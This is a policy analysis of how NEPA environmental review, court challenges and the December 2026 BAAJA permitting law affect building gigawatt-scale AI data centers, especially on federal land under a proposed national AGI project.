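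Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, argues for speed in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He proposes a National AGI Consortium with a private-sector majority on its board. It would coordinate permits and grid connections and fund shared research, but it could not develop AGI products. Pham expects critics to object that officials allocate money badly, that federal programs are slow, and that companies will capture the benefits. To address these objections, he proposes competitive contracts, payments tied to milestones, independent audits, and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue.

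Pham models his proposed consortium on Sematech, which helped American chipmakers recover from Japanese competition after 1987. The government and 14 companies shared Sematech's budget of $200 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of a gigawatt-scale site, so Sematech is weak evidence of whether the same safeguards would work at that scale. Pham's consortium would mostly act as a regulator and financier, so it would not give the government a cluster of its own.

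Critics also object that a public project would duplicate private investment. Harris and Harris largely agree. They put the big cloud companies' planned infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and conclude that the government could hardly pay for the whole project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few very rich owners. More private spending does not address that objection. To address it, the government would need control of the existing sites more than it would need new ones.

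A national project could also speed up an international race. Harris and Harris accept that China would notice the project's power use, accelerate its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. They answer that China is already racing, and cite its announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI, about $137 billion at market exchange rates. They also favor covert operations to slow China down, although they admit these could lead to escalation. Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A publicly declared race would probably leave the government less time.

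Supporters and opponents both worry about concentrated power but see the danger in different places. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that others may use to cause great harm. Thierer fears that the state would harm competition and free speech if it owned the technology. Harris and Harris worry about both, and warn that a political appointee in charge of a superintelligence project could become more powerful than any past leader. They want several people to approve major decisions, legal protection for whistleblowers, and overseers who talk to the researchers directly. They say these checks should be in place before the project needs them, but admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for anything like it.

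## When NEPA applies to a data center, and how long it takes

Harris and Harris want the president to exempt secure AI sites from NEPA, the 1970 environmental review law. The law doesn't apply to most private data centers, so an exemption would matter most for a site the government owns or leases out.

NEPA requires a federal agency to study the likely effects of a major decision, consider alternatives, and publish what it finds, but the agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency could find that a data center's turbines would worsen the air in a valley and still approve the lease, as long as no other law forbade it. The rest of this section describes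 the law as it stood through November 2026.

### The trigger and the three levels of review

NEPA applies to a "major federal action", meaning a decision under substantial federal control and responsibility. Building something, leasing land, issuing a permit and awarding a grant can all qualify. Congress's 2023 amendments exclude projects with little or no federal money, and projects with so little federal involvement that the agency cannot control the outcome. They also exclude loans and other aid when the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses the money. An agency can also skip NEPA review if the law gives it no choice about the decision, or if another statute conflicts with NEPA. The Department of Energy, for example, does not conduct NEPA reviews of its emergency orders to keep power plants running.

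If NEPA does apply, the agency chooses among three levels of review.

| | Categorical exclusion | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When agencies use it | for a class of actions that normally has no significant effect | when significant effects are unlikely, or nobody knows | when significant effects are reasonably foreseeable |
| Share of all reviews | about 95% | about 4% | 1% or less |
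| Page limit since 2023 | none | 75 | 150, or 300 for extraordinary complexity |
| Deadline since 2023 | none | one year | two years |
| Typical time | days or weeks | about 10 to 14 months | 26 months (median in 2024) |

An environmental assessment ends either with a finding of no significant impact, which lets the agency go ahead, or with a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. The agency can avoid the full statement by requiring measures that keep the effects from being significant. Even an action covered by a categorical exclusion may need a longer review if something unusual about the site, such as a rare habitat, makes harm more likely.

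Congress's page limits have had a modest effect. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes low-emission energy, analyzed about 32,000 energy-related reviews. After the 2023 law, 83 percent of the assessments that agencies finished met the 75-page limit, but 35 percent of impact statements still ran past 300 pages, not counting appendices.

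The deadlines are hard to enforce because an agency can extend them, and a project's sponsor can sue only after the agency has missed one. A mining company in Montana sued in February 2024, and six months later the court ruled that the suit was too early because the agency might still finish on time or extend its deadline. The agency published its statement in June 2025.

### One site, on private land and on federal land

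A company that builds a 1 GW data center on its own farmland with its own money does not need a NEPA review if no federal agency has to approve anything, however large the site is. County and state permits are not federal actions, even when the state is administering a federal law. Zapatka and Landau note that around 95 percent of US solar capacity is likewise on private land, where projects generally need no federal decision that would trigger NEPA.

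A single change to a data center plan, such as filling a wetland or adding an interstate gas pipeline or a reactor, can trigger review by a federal agency. The agency mainly reviews the part of the project it controls, such as the pipeline. The Congressional Research Service's list of projects includes Energy Transfer's planned pipeline across Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, which would partly serve data centers, and Fermi America's proposed reactors at its campus in Carson County, Texas.

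A private developer can often avoid NEPA review by moving a building away from a wetland or choosing a different power source. Amazon's plans in Ohio, for example, include fuel cells and a gas pipeline that stays within the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would not normally have to approve such a pipeline.

Leasing Department of Energy land for the same buildings is a federal action, because the department can refuse the lease or attach conditions to it. Unless an exclusion applies, officials must prepare an environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. If the site included a gigawatt of gas turbines, it would be hard to argue that the effects are insignificant.

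For a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and decides what to study. It then compares the proposal with alternatives, which can include not building, and publishes a final statement. Finally, it issues a record of decision explaining its choice. The developer normally cannot start construction on the federal land before then.

For environmental impact statements agencies finished between 2021 and 2024, the median time from notice to decision was 30 months. At Abilene, Epoch AI expected the last of eight buildings to be running 29 months after land clearing began. A private builder on suitable land could therefore finish a site of about a gigawatt in the time a federal agency typically takes to decide whether to allow one. Some of the government's wait can overlap with design work and the queue for turbines and transformers. If the loss that Phillips-Robins and colleagues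 calculated for a 100 MW site grows in proportion to size, each extra year of delay would cost about $5.5 billion in lost value at 1 GW.

It is less certain whether NEPA applies when the federal government funds a data center on private land. A small grant with few conditions may not trigger NEPA, while a large one that lets officials shape the project probably does. A government that only buys computing time from a private site has a good argument that it doesn't control the construction. NEPA review is most clearly triggered when the government is the site's owner or landlord, the roles that also give it the most control.

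### Where the "five years" figure comes from

The common claim that an environmental impact statement takes about five years probably comes from older federal data, which R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* cites. The average rose from 3.4 years in 2010 to 5.2 years in 2016, and was 4.5 years over the whole period of the data.

The newer figure of about two years comes from the same White House office, the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. Most of the gap between the old and new figures disappears once the measurements match:

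```
average, notice to decision, 2010-2018             4.5 years
median instead of average                          3.5 years
stopping at the final statement, not the decision  3.2 years
statements finished in 2024 only                   2.2 years
```

So more than half of the difference comes from changes in measurement, and one year of it comes from faster reviews. The average is higher than the median because a few reviews take very long. Agencies finished 542 of the statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The Institute for Progress's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) mistakenly attributes a median of more than four years to the council's latest data, in which the medians are all well below four years.

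The best single number for planning is the 2.5-year median from formal notice to decision, because a developer needs the decision as well as the environmental study. The average for the same years is higher, at 3.8 years, because some reviews take much longer. Neither figure includes the preparation before the notice, which can be long. The council counts only finished environmental impact statements, so its figures leave out any review still under way, even one that began in 2020. Its data also combine reviews of power plants with reviews of forest plans and regulations, and include pauses that developers caused.

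Energy projects seem to take a little longer than the recent norm. Zapatka and Landau found that impact statements took a median of 33 months for low-carbon energy projects and 21 months for solar farms. They used records going back to about 2010 and measured the time to the final decision, which probably explains much of the difference from the council's 2024 figure.

Data on the shorter reviews are less complete. The Department of Transportation averaged 9.6 months for assessments that it both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which leaves out slow ones. Zapatka and Landau give a median of 10 months for all low-carbon energy assessments but nearly 14 months (421 days) for the standard type. The two medians probably come from different subsets of their incomplete records. An agency that could defend using an assessment instead of a full statement for an AI site would save well over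 a year.

### Lawsuits and vacatur

Opponents can challenge a finished review in court. NEPA doesn't give them a right to sue, so they use the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. A plaintiff must have something concrete at stake, such as living near the site, and should usually have raised the objection during the agency's comment period. Plaintiffs normally have six years to sue, but two years for large projects in a federal fast-track program called FAST-41. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that federal courts have historically heard 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, while the law applies to more than 100,000 federal actions.

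A judge who finds a NEPA violation can send the decision back to the agency for more work and leave the approval in force, cancel the approval (known as vacatur), or order work on the project to stop. Courts have treated vacatur as the ordinary remedy, but many weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption vacatur would cause.

A power line in Virginia shows how much depends on whether an agency prepares a full environmental impact statement. In February 2019, after more than seven years of permitting, Dominion Energy switched on a line across the James River. Three days later, a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared a full statement. Opponents wanted the 17 towers in the river taken down, although the line was already serving 600,000 people. A lower court let the line keep operating while the Corps did the extra study. The Institute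 for Progress, a think tank that wants faster construction, reports that the study was still unfinished in early 2026. Dominion is a private utility, but NEPA applied because its route needed a federal permit. A data center that depends on a similar line could face the same problem even if the data center itself has no federal lease.

Government agencies won about 80 percent of the 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, according to a Breakthrough Institute study cited by the Institute for Progress. Both groups are critical of slow permitting. The median time from the agency's approval to the final ruling was nearly two years, and 7 percent of cases took more than six years. NEPA lawsuits in general are probably shorter, because these figures leave out cases that settled or ended in a lower court.

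Agencies' high win rate has two plausible interpretations. The Breakthrough Institute concludes that the lawsuits mostly serve to delay projects, and ten organizations brought nearly half of the energy cases in its sample. But agencies may win so often because the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful, and the study doesn't show which interpretation is right.

A lawsuit does not automatically stop construction, because the approval stays in force unless a judge suspends or cancels it. A judge asked for an early halt must consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win and to suffer irreparable harm. Lenders may still refuse to finance buildings that a court could shut down. If a project waits for the lawsuit to end, 30 months of review and two years in court add up to about four and a half years. Five years is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a federal site if opponents take the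 case to an appeals court, though the review alone usually takes much less time.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. It had studied the railway but not the extra drilling and refining the railway would make possible, and an appeals court cancelled the approval. The justices reversed that ruling 8 to 0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe agencies substantial deference about what to study and in how much detail, and that agencies need not analyze projects that are separate in time or place. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of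 what it would carry.

For an AI campus on federal land, the agency would still have to consider the exhaust from turbines on the site, including pollution that drifts downwind. It could probably leave out the gas wells that supply the turbines. It is less clear whether the agency would have to consider a power plant that a utility builds some distance away. Kranz and Perls (2025) warn in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the ruling makes it harder to tell a separate project from illegal "segmentation", in which an agency splits one project into pieces so that each looks harmless. A developer who applied separately for a campus and its dedicated power plant would raise that question.

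The Court also suggested that a flawed environmental impact statement need not lead a court to vacate a project's approval unless the agency might reject the project after further study. That would help a builder a great deal, but it does not bind lower courts because the Court had found no flaw in the railway's statement.

The government-wide rules for carrying out NEPA, which the Council on Environmental Quality had issued since 1978, ended at about the same time. The council withdrew them on April 11, 2025, after an order from President Trump and court decisions that questioned its authority. Each agency now relies on the statute and its own procedures. Interior adopted an emergency process that allows 28 days for an impact statement on certain energy projects. *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission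 proposed a major rewrite of its NEPA rules in July 2026. Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, a sponsor that pays 125 percent of the expected cost of a review gets a deadline of six months for an assessment or one year for a statement.

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with the equipment and energy projects that serve them. A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. A gigawatt-scale site easily meets the first two criteria.

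For a government financier, the order's most important provision tells agencies to presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control, and so does not trigger NEPA. In the earlier example of a $31.7 billion site, that would allow almost $16 billion of federal aid without a review. But the statutory test is how much control the agency has, not what share it pays. If the government put in $15 billion and demanded the right to choose the site, approve the design and reserve the chips, a court could easily find substantial control. The government can rely on the presumption most safely when its funding gives it little say over the project.

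The order also asks agencies to create new categorical exclusions that would cover data center projects. An agency may create one only for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*, an appeals court rejected a Forest Service exclusion for controlled burns of up to 4,500 acres, partly because the agency had gathered data to justify a choice it had already made. An exclusion for a substation on developed land should be easier to defend than one for a gigawatt-scale campus with its own turbines.

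Congress has more freedom than agencies to create exclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains that an exclusion written into law can cover actions with significant effects and take effect immediately. When Congress passed a law in December 2015 telling the Federal Railroad Administration to create some exclusions through the normal process, the agency took until October 2018.

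The U.S. Department of Energy's latest procedures, *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), give its officials more discretion. The department issued them on July 13, 2026 as guidance, not regulation, and officials may depart from them case by case. An applicant can write the environmental assessment or impact statement itself, but the department must check it independently and take responsibility for it. Officials do not have to publish a draft impact statement for comment. The deadline period starts only after the department decides which level of review is necessary, so earlier work does not count toward it.

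These changes should shorten many reviews on department land, but the department still has to explain its decision well enough to survive a lawsuit.

### Other federal reviews, and two exemptions

Three other laws can apply even when NEPA does not cause a delay. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who fills protected wetlands or streams needs a permit from the Army Corps. Small losses can qualify for a general permit with standard conditions, but the usual one for commercial buildings covers losses only up to half an acre. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials and can stop a project outright, because agencies may not approve one likely to jeopardize a protected species. Its ban on harming protected animals also applies on private land. The National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to look for historic places, including sites important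 to tribes, and to consult about limiting damage, though they may then go ahead. To speed up two of these processes, Executive Order 14318 calls for a single species consultation on common construction work over ten years and directs the Army to consider a general wetlands permit for data center projects.

Congress has already exempted some computer chip factories from NEPA. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for these factories, but the grants could have triggered federal reviews of projects on private land that would otherwise have avoided them. In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted a factory's federal aid from NEPA if construction had begun by the end of 2024, if the aid was a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants made up no more than 10 percent of the cost.

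Applied to the $31.7 billion AI site, the third test would allow about $3.2 billion in grants, a fifth of what Trump's order presumes to be safe. But the chip exemption is much firmer because Congress set its percentage by statute. Courts have to apply that percentage, while they can disagree with a president's reading of "substantial control".

The exemption did not remove every obstacle. Micron's planned factories near Syracuse, New York, still needed a wetlands permit and a state environmental review. The company broke ground in early 2026, more than three years after it announced the project. For factories already under construction, the law mainly removed the risk that accepting federal money would interrupt the work. An AI program could use a similar law to support private sites. It would be less useful to an agency that wanted to own a site, because the chip law exempted financial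 aid, not government construction.

The border barriers are a closer precedent for a government-built data center, and their exemption is far broader. A 1996 immigration law, which Congress strengthened in 2005, lets the secretary of homeland security waive any legal requirement in order to speed construction of barriers and roads near the border. Opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds, must file within 60 days, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court. The Bush administration waived more than 30 laws in 2008 for about 470 miles of border, and the Biden administration waived 26 laws in 2023 for part of one Texas county.

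These waivers removed environmental lawsuits as a serious obstacle, but the government still needed land. During Trump's first term it built about 450 miles of barrier, most of it replacing older structures and much of it on federal land. Work was slower in Texas, where private owners held most of the route and officials had to acquire it tract by tract. A federal AI campus on land the government already owned would avoid that problem, but it would still need turbines, transformers and chips, which a waiver would not supply.

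The waivers also led to harm that a review might have reduced. GAO reported in 2023 that a contractor's explosives had damaged Monument Hill, a site in Arizona sacred to the Tohono O'odham people. NEPA would have required officials to describe the likely damage and consider alternatives before the work began, though it could not have forbidden the blasting.

### The case for keeping the reviews

NEPA's defenders argue that critics blame it for delays that have other causes. Zapatka and Landau found that 91 percent of energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong environmental regulation, says environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. Lack of financing, understaffed agencies, scarce equipment and local opposition can all delay a project while its review is still open. California's railway fits this argument,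 since land and utility work delayed the Central Valley section long after it had its main environmental approvals.

The 91 percent figure is weak evidence about a gigawatt-scale site, though. Many exclusions cover routine administration, research grants or small repairs, and the few actions that need full statements include most of the largest infrastructure projects. Zapatka and Landau acknowledge that a few big projects can matter out of proportion to their number, and they did not test whether NEPA caused delays.

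A stronger argument is that rushed reviews may not save time. Kranz and Perls expect agencies that cut public comment and analysis too far to face more lawsuits and other opposition. *Seven County* requires judges to defer to agencies, but it left in place earlier rulings that require a "hard look" at environmental effects. An agency that skips difficult questions about a gas plant's effects saves a few months but gives opponents a stronger case. The prediction is plausible, but most of the new procedures are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on lawsuits.

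NEPA's defenders also value the review for its own sake. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* treats the *Seven County* ruling as part of a wider trend of courts using other legal doctrines to weaken environmental protection. Hanford's planners never had to publish an environmental study. For people who live beside a federal AI site, such a study may be the only chance to learn what the turbines will emit before they are installed.

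Zapatka and Landau would rather have agencies use the existing law better, with more permitting staff and more "tiered" reviews, in which an agency first studies a whole program of similar projects and then does a shorter review for each site. These site-specific statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones, though the samples were small. The program study took a median of 914 days. For a single AI site, the two steps would take about 1,500 days, over a year longer than one standard statement. Tiering would save time only if the government planned several sites and started the program study well before it needed the first one.

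## The permitting law of December 2026

President Trump changed many of these rules on December 3, 2026, when he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, had introduced it on September 30 as S. 5653. The Senate put the text into an unrelated tax bill, H.R. 2347, and passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House accepted the Senate's text 249 to 176 on December 1.

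The House passed a forerunner, the SPEED Act, by 221 to 196 in December 2025. That bill aimed to reduce the number of federal actions that trigger NEPA, according to CIO Dive, and its sponsor, Bruce Westerman, promoted it partly as a way to lead the world in AI. BAAJA builds on the SPEED Act and a House bill about water permits, according to ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporters' summary. BAAJA also covers endangered species, historic places and interstate power lines.

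Senators rewrote parts of the bill in November, so many explainers describe provisions that have since changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) covers the September draft section by section. *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by Democratic staff on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees, lists the later revisions. The table relies mainly on that list and on Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), a trade article published after the signing. Its last two rows rely on Heinrich's fact sheet on the September draft, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources.

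| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue over a NEPA review | six years, or two for projects in the FAST-41 program | 150 days |
| Who may sue | people with something concrete at stake, who had usually raised the objection earlier | people who raised the issue in the comment period and allege direct harm |
| What a court may order | a corrected review, cancellation of the approval, or a halt to work | a corrected review, while work continues |
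| Revoking a permit | whenever the relevant law allowed it | only on listed grounds, once a project has all its federal permits |
| Nationwide wetlands permits | five-year terms | ten-year terms |
| Interstate power lines | federal approval over a state's objection only in designated corridors | broader federal authority, with federal and state reviews at the same time |
| Grid costs of data centers | voluntary commitments | data centers pay all the transmission costs they cause |

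### Which projects need a review

NEPA already exempted projects with little federal money or too little federal control. BAAJA adds more exemptions, mostly for small or routine work. For example, the November revision exempts a project funded by the Department of Transportation only if the federal share is under $10 million, which is about 0.03 percent of the cost of the $31.7 billion site in the earlier example. A lease of federal land will probably still trigger NEPA.

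Changes to the level of review could help more. In the draft that the Congressional Research Service summarized, an agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, though not overlapping ones that depend on size, acreage or cost. This works only if each part of the project fits an exclusion, and a gigawatt of new gas turbines probably doesn't fit any. The draft also lets an agency skip its own study if a state, a tribe or another federal process has produced an equivalent one. California and New York have general environmental review laws that might qualify, but Texas and Tennessee have no such laws. Other agencies must accept the lead agency's choice of review level.

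The bill helps gas pipelines and power lines more directly. The R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) supports its categorical exclusions for upgrading existing gas pipelines and for reconductoring, which means replacing a power line's wires with ones that carry more power. A group of law professors opposes the pipeline provisions. Their letter to House leaders, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues, 2026), lists them among the act's twelve most harmful. The pipeline exclusion could remove a federal review of the fuel supply for an AI site next to an existing pipeline. A new pipeline across several states would probably still need one.

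### Lawsuits after approval

Joule Post contrasts the 150-day limit for filing suit with the previous limit of six years. The practical change is smaller for a gigawatt-scale campus, which could have joined the FAST-41 program, where opponents had only two years to sue. Still, a lender can wait out 150 days much more easily than two years. The new limit applies to every suit filed since December 3, 2026, so opponents may already have lost the chance to challenge approvals from before early July 2026.

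For projects whose public comment periods come after the signing, people can sue under NEPA only if they raised their objection during that period. A neighbor who first learns of a campus when construction starts will have no case. The Department of Energy's July 2026 procedures let officials skip publishing a draft impact statement for comment. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes BAAJA as writing public comment into the statute, so the department will probably have to revise those procedures.

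Most NEPA cases will skip the trial court and start in the federal appeals court for the region where the project is located. Cases about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act will go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Opponents of a single campus might therefore have to challenge its lease in one court and its interstate pipeline in another.

The biggest change is that even if challengers win, a court can no longer cancel a project's approval because of a flawed NEPA review. It can only send the review back to the agency, and the developer can keep building in the meantime. A judge also can't order an early halt based only on a possible NEPA violation. In the James River case, a judge chose to let Dominion's power line operate while the Army Corps did the study it had skipped, an outcome that is automatic under BAAJA.

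Camacho and colleagues describe the ban on pausing projects as covering environmental review and historic preservation, so courts can probably still stop work for other reasons. For example, if a campus threatens a protected species, opponents could seek a court order under the Endangered Species Act.

### Limits on revoking permits

Under Section 1401, once a project has every federal permit it needs for construction or operation, an agency can revoke, reopen or change a permit only for certain reasons, such as a court decision or "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate harm", including harm to health or the environment.

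In November senators added another reason for revoking permits, which covers any action an agency takes under an applicable law or regulation. A broad reading would let agencies revoke permits much as they did before. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that often sues federal agencies, considers the wording so vague that nobody can predict how courts will interpret it, and expects extensive litigation. Developers will not know how secure their permits are until courts decide what the wording means.

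This protection would make it harder for a later administration to use federal permits to restrict an AI campus that an earlier one had approved. If the government wants lasting control over what the chips do, it should put that control in the lease or contract at the start.

Section 1402 adds a financial penalty by letting a developer sue if agencies have treated its type of project unfairly compared with the previous ten years. Camacho and colleagues warn that a developer who shows a sharp rise in denials could recover at least half, and possibly all, of its construction spending at public expense. But the November revision also requires evidence of bad faith and lets the government give a lawful explanation for the pattern. The provision would be hard to use for AI campuses on federal land anyway, because there is almost no ten-year record for comparison.

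Agencies also face more pressure to decide quickly. According to Earthjustice, Section 1403 appears to set a one-year deadline, enforceable in court, for decisions about building or operating a project that needs neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement. Another provision bars an agency's head from official travel while the agency fails to resolve a dispute or delay it caused.

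### Wetlands, wildlife and historic places

BAAJA extends the term of nationwide permits, the general permits for small wetland losses, from five years to ten. That gives a campus built in stages a better chance of finishing under one set of conditions. The longer term doesn't raise the half-acre limit for commercial buildings, so a site that fills more than that still needs an individual permit.

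States can block some federal permits by refusing to certify that a project will meet water quality standards. Joule Post reports that under BAAJA, a state needs clear and convincing evidence to refuse, and has nine months to decide on certain gas and transmission projects. The law gives states time to write their own rules on what a complete application must contain.

Consultation on endangered species now has shorter deadlines, tied to those for the NEPA review. States can take over the consultation from federal wildlife officials, though a developer can choose to stay with the federal process. The new deadlines save no time if the two reviews would have run at the same time anyway.

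The Institute for Progress says the bill's historic preservation provisions write the duty to consult into law while giving agencies more power to decide. Earthjustice objects that narrower definitions will leave some damage outside the law, and that tribal preservation offices will face unworkable deadlines and could lose federal grants for missing them. In November senators deleted a line saying agencies "may consult" tribes. That improved the bill, but Earthjustice still considers the tribes' role much weaker than before. The issue would matter at places like Hanford, where tribes have had claims since before the Army took the land.

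### Power lines and the cost of the grid

A single state can hold up a transmission line that would mainly serve its neighbors. Before the law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could already approve a line in a designated corridor if a state refused or delayed. Camacho and colleagues cite this existing power as a reason not to accept the rest of the law in exchange for strengthening it. But FERC approved no lines this way in the two decades after Congress created the power in 2005, so supporters had good reason to want a stronger version.

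In Heinrich's account, BAAJA gives FERC more authority over major interstate lines and lets it process applications while states are still reviewing theirs. The law also requires grid operators to plan lines between regions and to automate some of the studies for connecting new power plants. Those studies are a serious bottleneck, and Joule Post cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing that plants completed between 2018 and 2024 typically took about four and a half years from their request to operation. A new transmission line typically takes ten years, so developers who break ground on a campus in the next year or two should not count on one. New wires on an existing line might help sooner.

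The law also makes data centers pay for all the transmission costs they cause, so that utilities cannot pass those costs on to households. This shouldn't deter anyone from building a gigawatt-scale site, because a $1 billion transmission bill would add about 3 percent to the cost of the $31.7 billion example. The requirement gives developers another reason to generate power on site, since a campus that uses the grid less will probably cause fewer of these costs. It probably depends on new FERC rules and changes to utilities' prices, so its effects will come later than those of the court provisions.

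### A 1 GW campus on federal land

Suppose the Department of Energy wants to lease land to a developer for a 1 GW campus with its own gas turbines, and publishes its notice of intent in January 2027. The calculation below uses the 30-month median from notice to decision, two years for a lawsuit that reaches an appeals court, and the 29 months Epoch AI expected all eight buildings at Abilene to take. It assumes construction begins only once lenders are satisfied.

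```
                                   before        under BAAJA
review, from notice to decision    30 months     30 months
wait because of lawsuits           24 months     0 to 5 months
construction                       29 months     29 months
total                              83 months     59 to 64 months
finished in                        Dec 2033      Dec 2031 to May 2032
```

BAAJA saves 19 to 24 months in this example. The saving is 24 months if lenders release the money on the day of the decision, which they could do because a court can no longer stop the project over its NEPA review. It is 19 months if they wait five months to see who sues. At the earlier estimate of about $5.5 billion in lost value per year of delay, the saving is worth roughly $9 billion to $11 billion. The law saves little time if nobody would have sued, or if the developer would have built during the lawsuit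 anyway.

The review itself may not get much shorter. Agencies can now reuse analysis from a similar project, and they must comment during the review instead of afterward. But the median impact statement took 26 months in 2024, so meeting the existing two-year deadline would save only two months. Stricter enforcement would shorten the slowest reviews more.

The department could save more time by choosing a lesser review. An environmental assessment typically takes 10 to 14 months, 16 to 20 months less than the full process. Until now, agencies that chose one risked a court demanding a full statement and canceling the approval while they wrote it. BAAJA removes the risk of cancellation, so officials risk much less by claiming that a gigawatt of turbines will have no significant effect. Greater use of these shorter reviews could become the law's largest effect on federal AI sites, even though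 no provision mentions it.

Other parts of the law provide some help for federal land. The Institute for Progress lists federal lands, leasing and rights-of-way among its twelve topics, and the Bureau of Land Management must decide on geothermal drilling permits within 60 days. The energy title's subtitles cover onshore and offshore energy, geothermal power, hydropower, legal claims and staffing. The law therefore seems more likely to help a campus through its power supply than through a new kind of data center lease, though Camacho and colleagues warn that BAAJA could also make it easier to put data centers themselves on public land.

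The law does not address several other causes of delay. None of its seven titles is devoted to the Clean Air Act, so the developer still needs an air permit for the turbines, usually from the state. The developer also has to wait for turbines, transformers and chips. Even without a lawsuit, the campus would take about twice as long as the one at Abilene, which was built on private land and took 29 months.

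The department can use the new court rules immediately, but it has until June 1, 2027, 180 days after the signing, to rewrite its own NEPA procedures. A review that begins in January would start under the old procedures, and officials might have to revise it partway through.

### Supporters and critics

The law divided groups that often work together. Labor unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a general business group, also supported it in its *Key Vote Letter in Support of S. 5653* (2026). *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (Treisman, 2026) reports that historic preservation and public health groups also opposed it.

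Supporters say that lawsuits delay useful projects that agencies have already studied. Joule Post cites a 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, which found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed a full impact statement were challenged in court. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. Lawsuits may not have caused all of that 15-month difference, because opponents are more likely to sue over large or badly sited projects that would have taken longer anyway. Camacho and colleagues reply that reviews were already 28 percent faster in 2024 than in 2020. That only partly answers the supporters, because faster reviews don't shorten the lawsuits that follow them.

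Critics have a stronger argument about enforcement. Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice argues that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce without real court remedies, especially against officials who act in bad faith (Sankar, 2026, *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*). At the example campus, a court could find in 2030 that the department had ignored the turbines' effect on a nearby town. The department would have to write a better study, but construction would continue. BAAJA removes the threat of cancellation. That threat gave officials a reason to do the study properly the first time, even though NEPA, as supporters can point out, never required an agency to choose the cleaner option.

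The Institute for Progress defends the limits on revoking permits as protection against political abuse that can threaten any kind of infrastructure. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits. Critics call the provision "forever permits" because it will also protect whatever this administration approves before it leaves office. The law professor Steve Vladeck makes that point in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (Vladeck, 2026), although he welcomes the changes to transmission. Both sides are right about the effect, since the limits will make future wind and solar permits more secure but will first protect gas projects approved in the next two years.

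The two sides also disagree about who benefits. Camacho and colleagues say AI data centers and fossil fuel companies benefit most, while some supporters have claimed that the law won't help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects that claim but also denies that the law is an unqualified benefit to the industry. This view seems right, because most private data centers never needed a NEPA review, so the law does little for the buildings themselves. It helps more with the pipelines and power lines that serve them, and most with sites on federal land.

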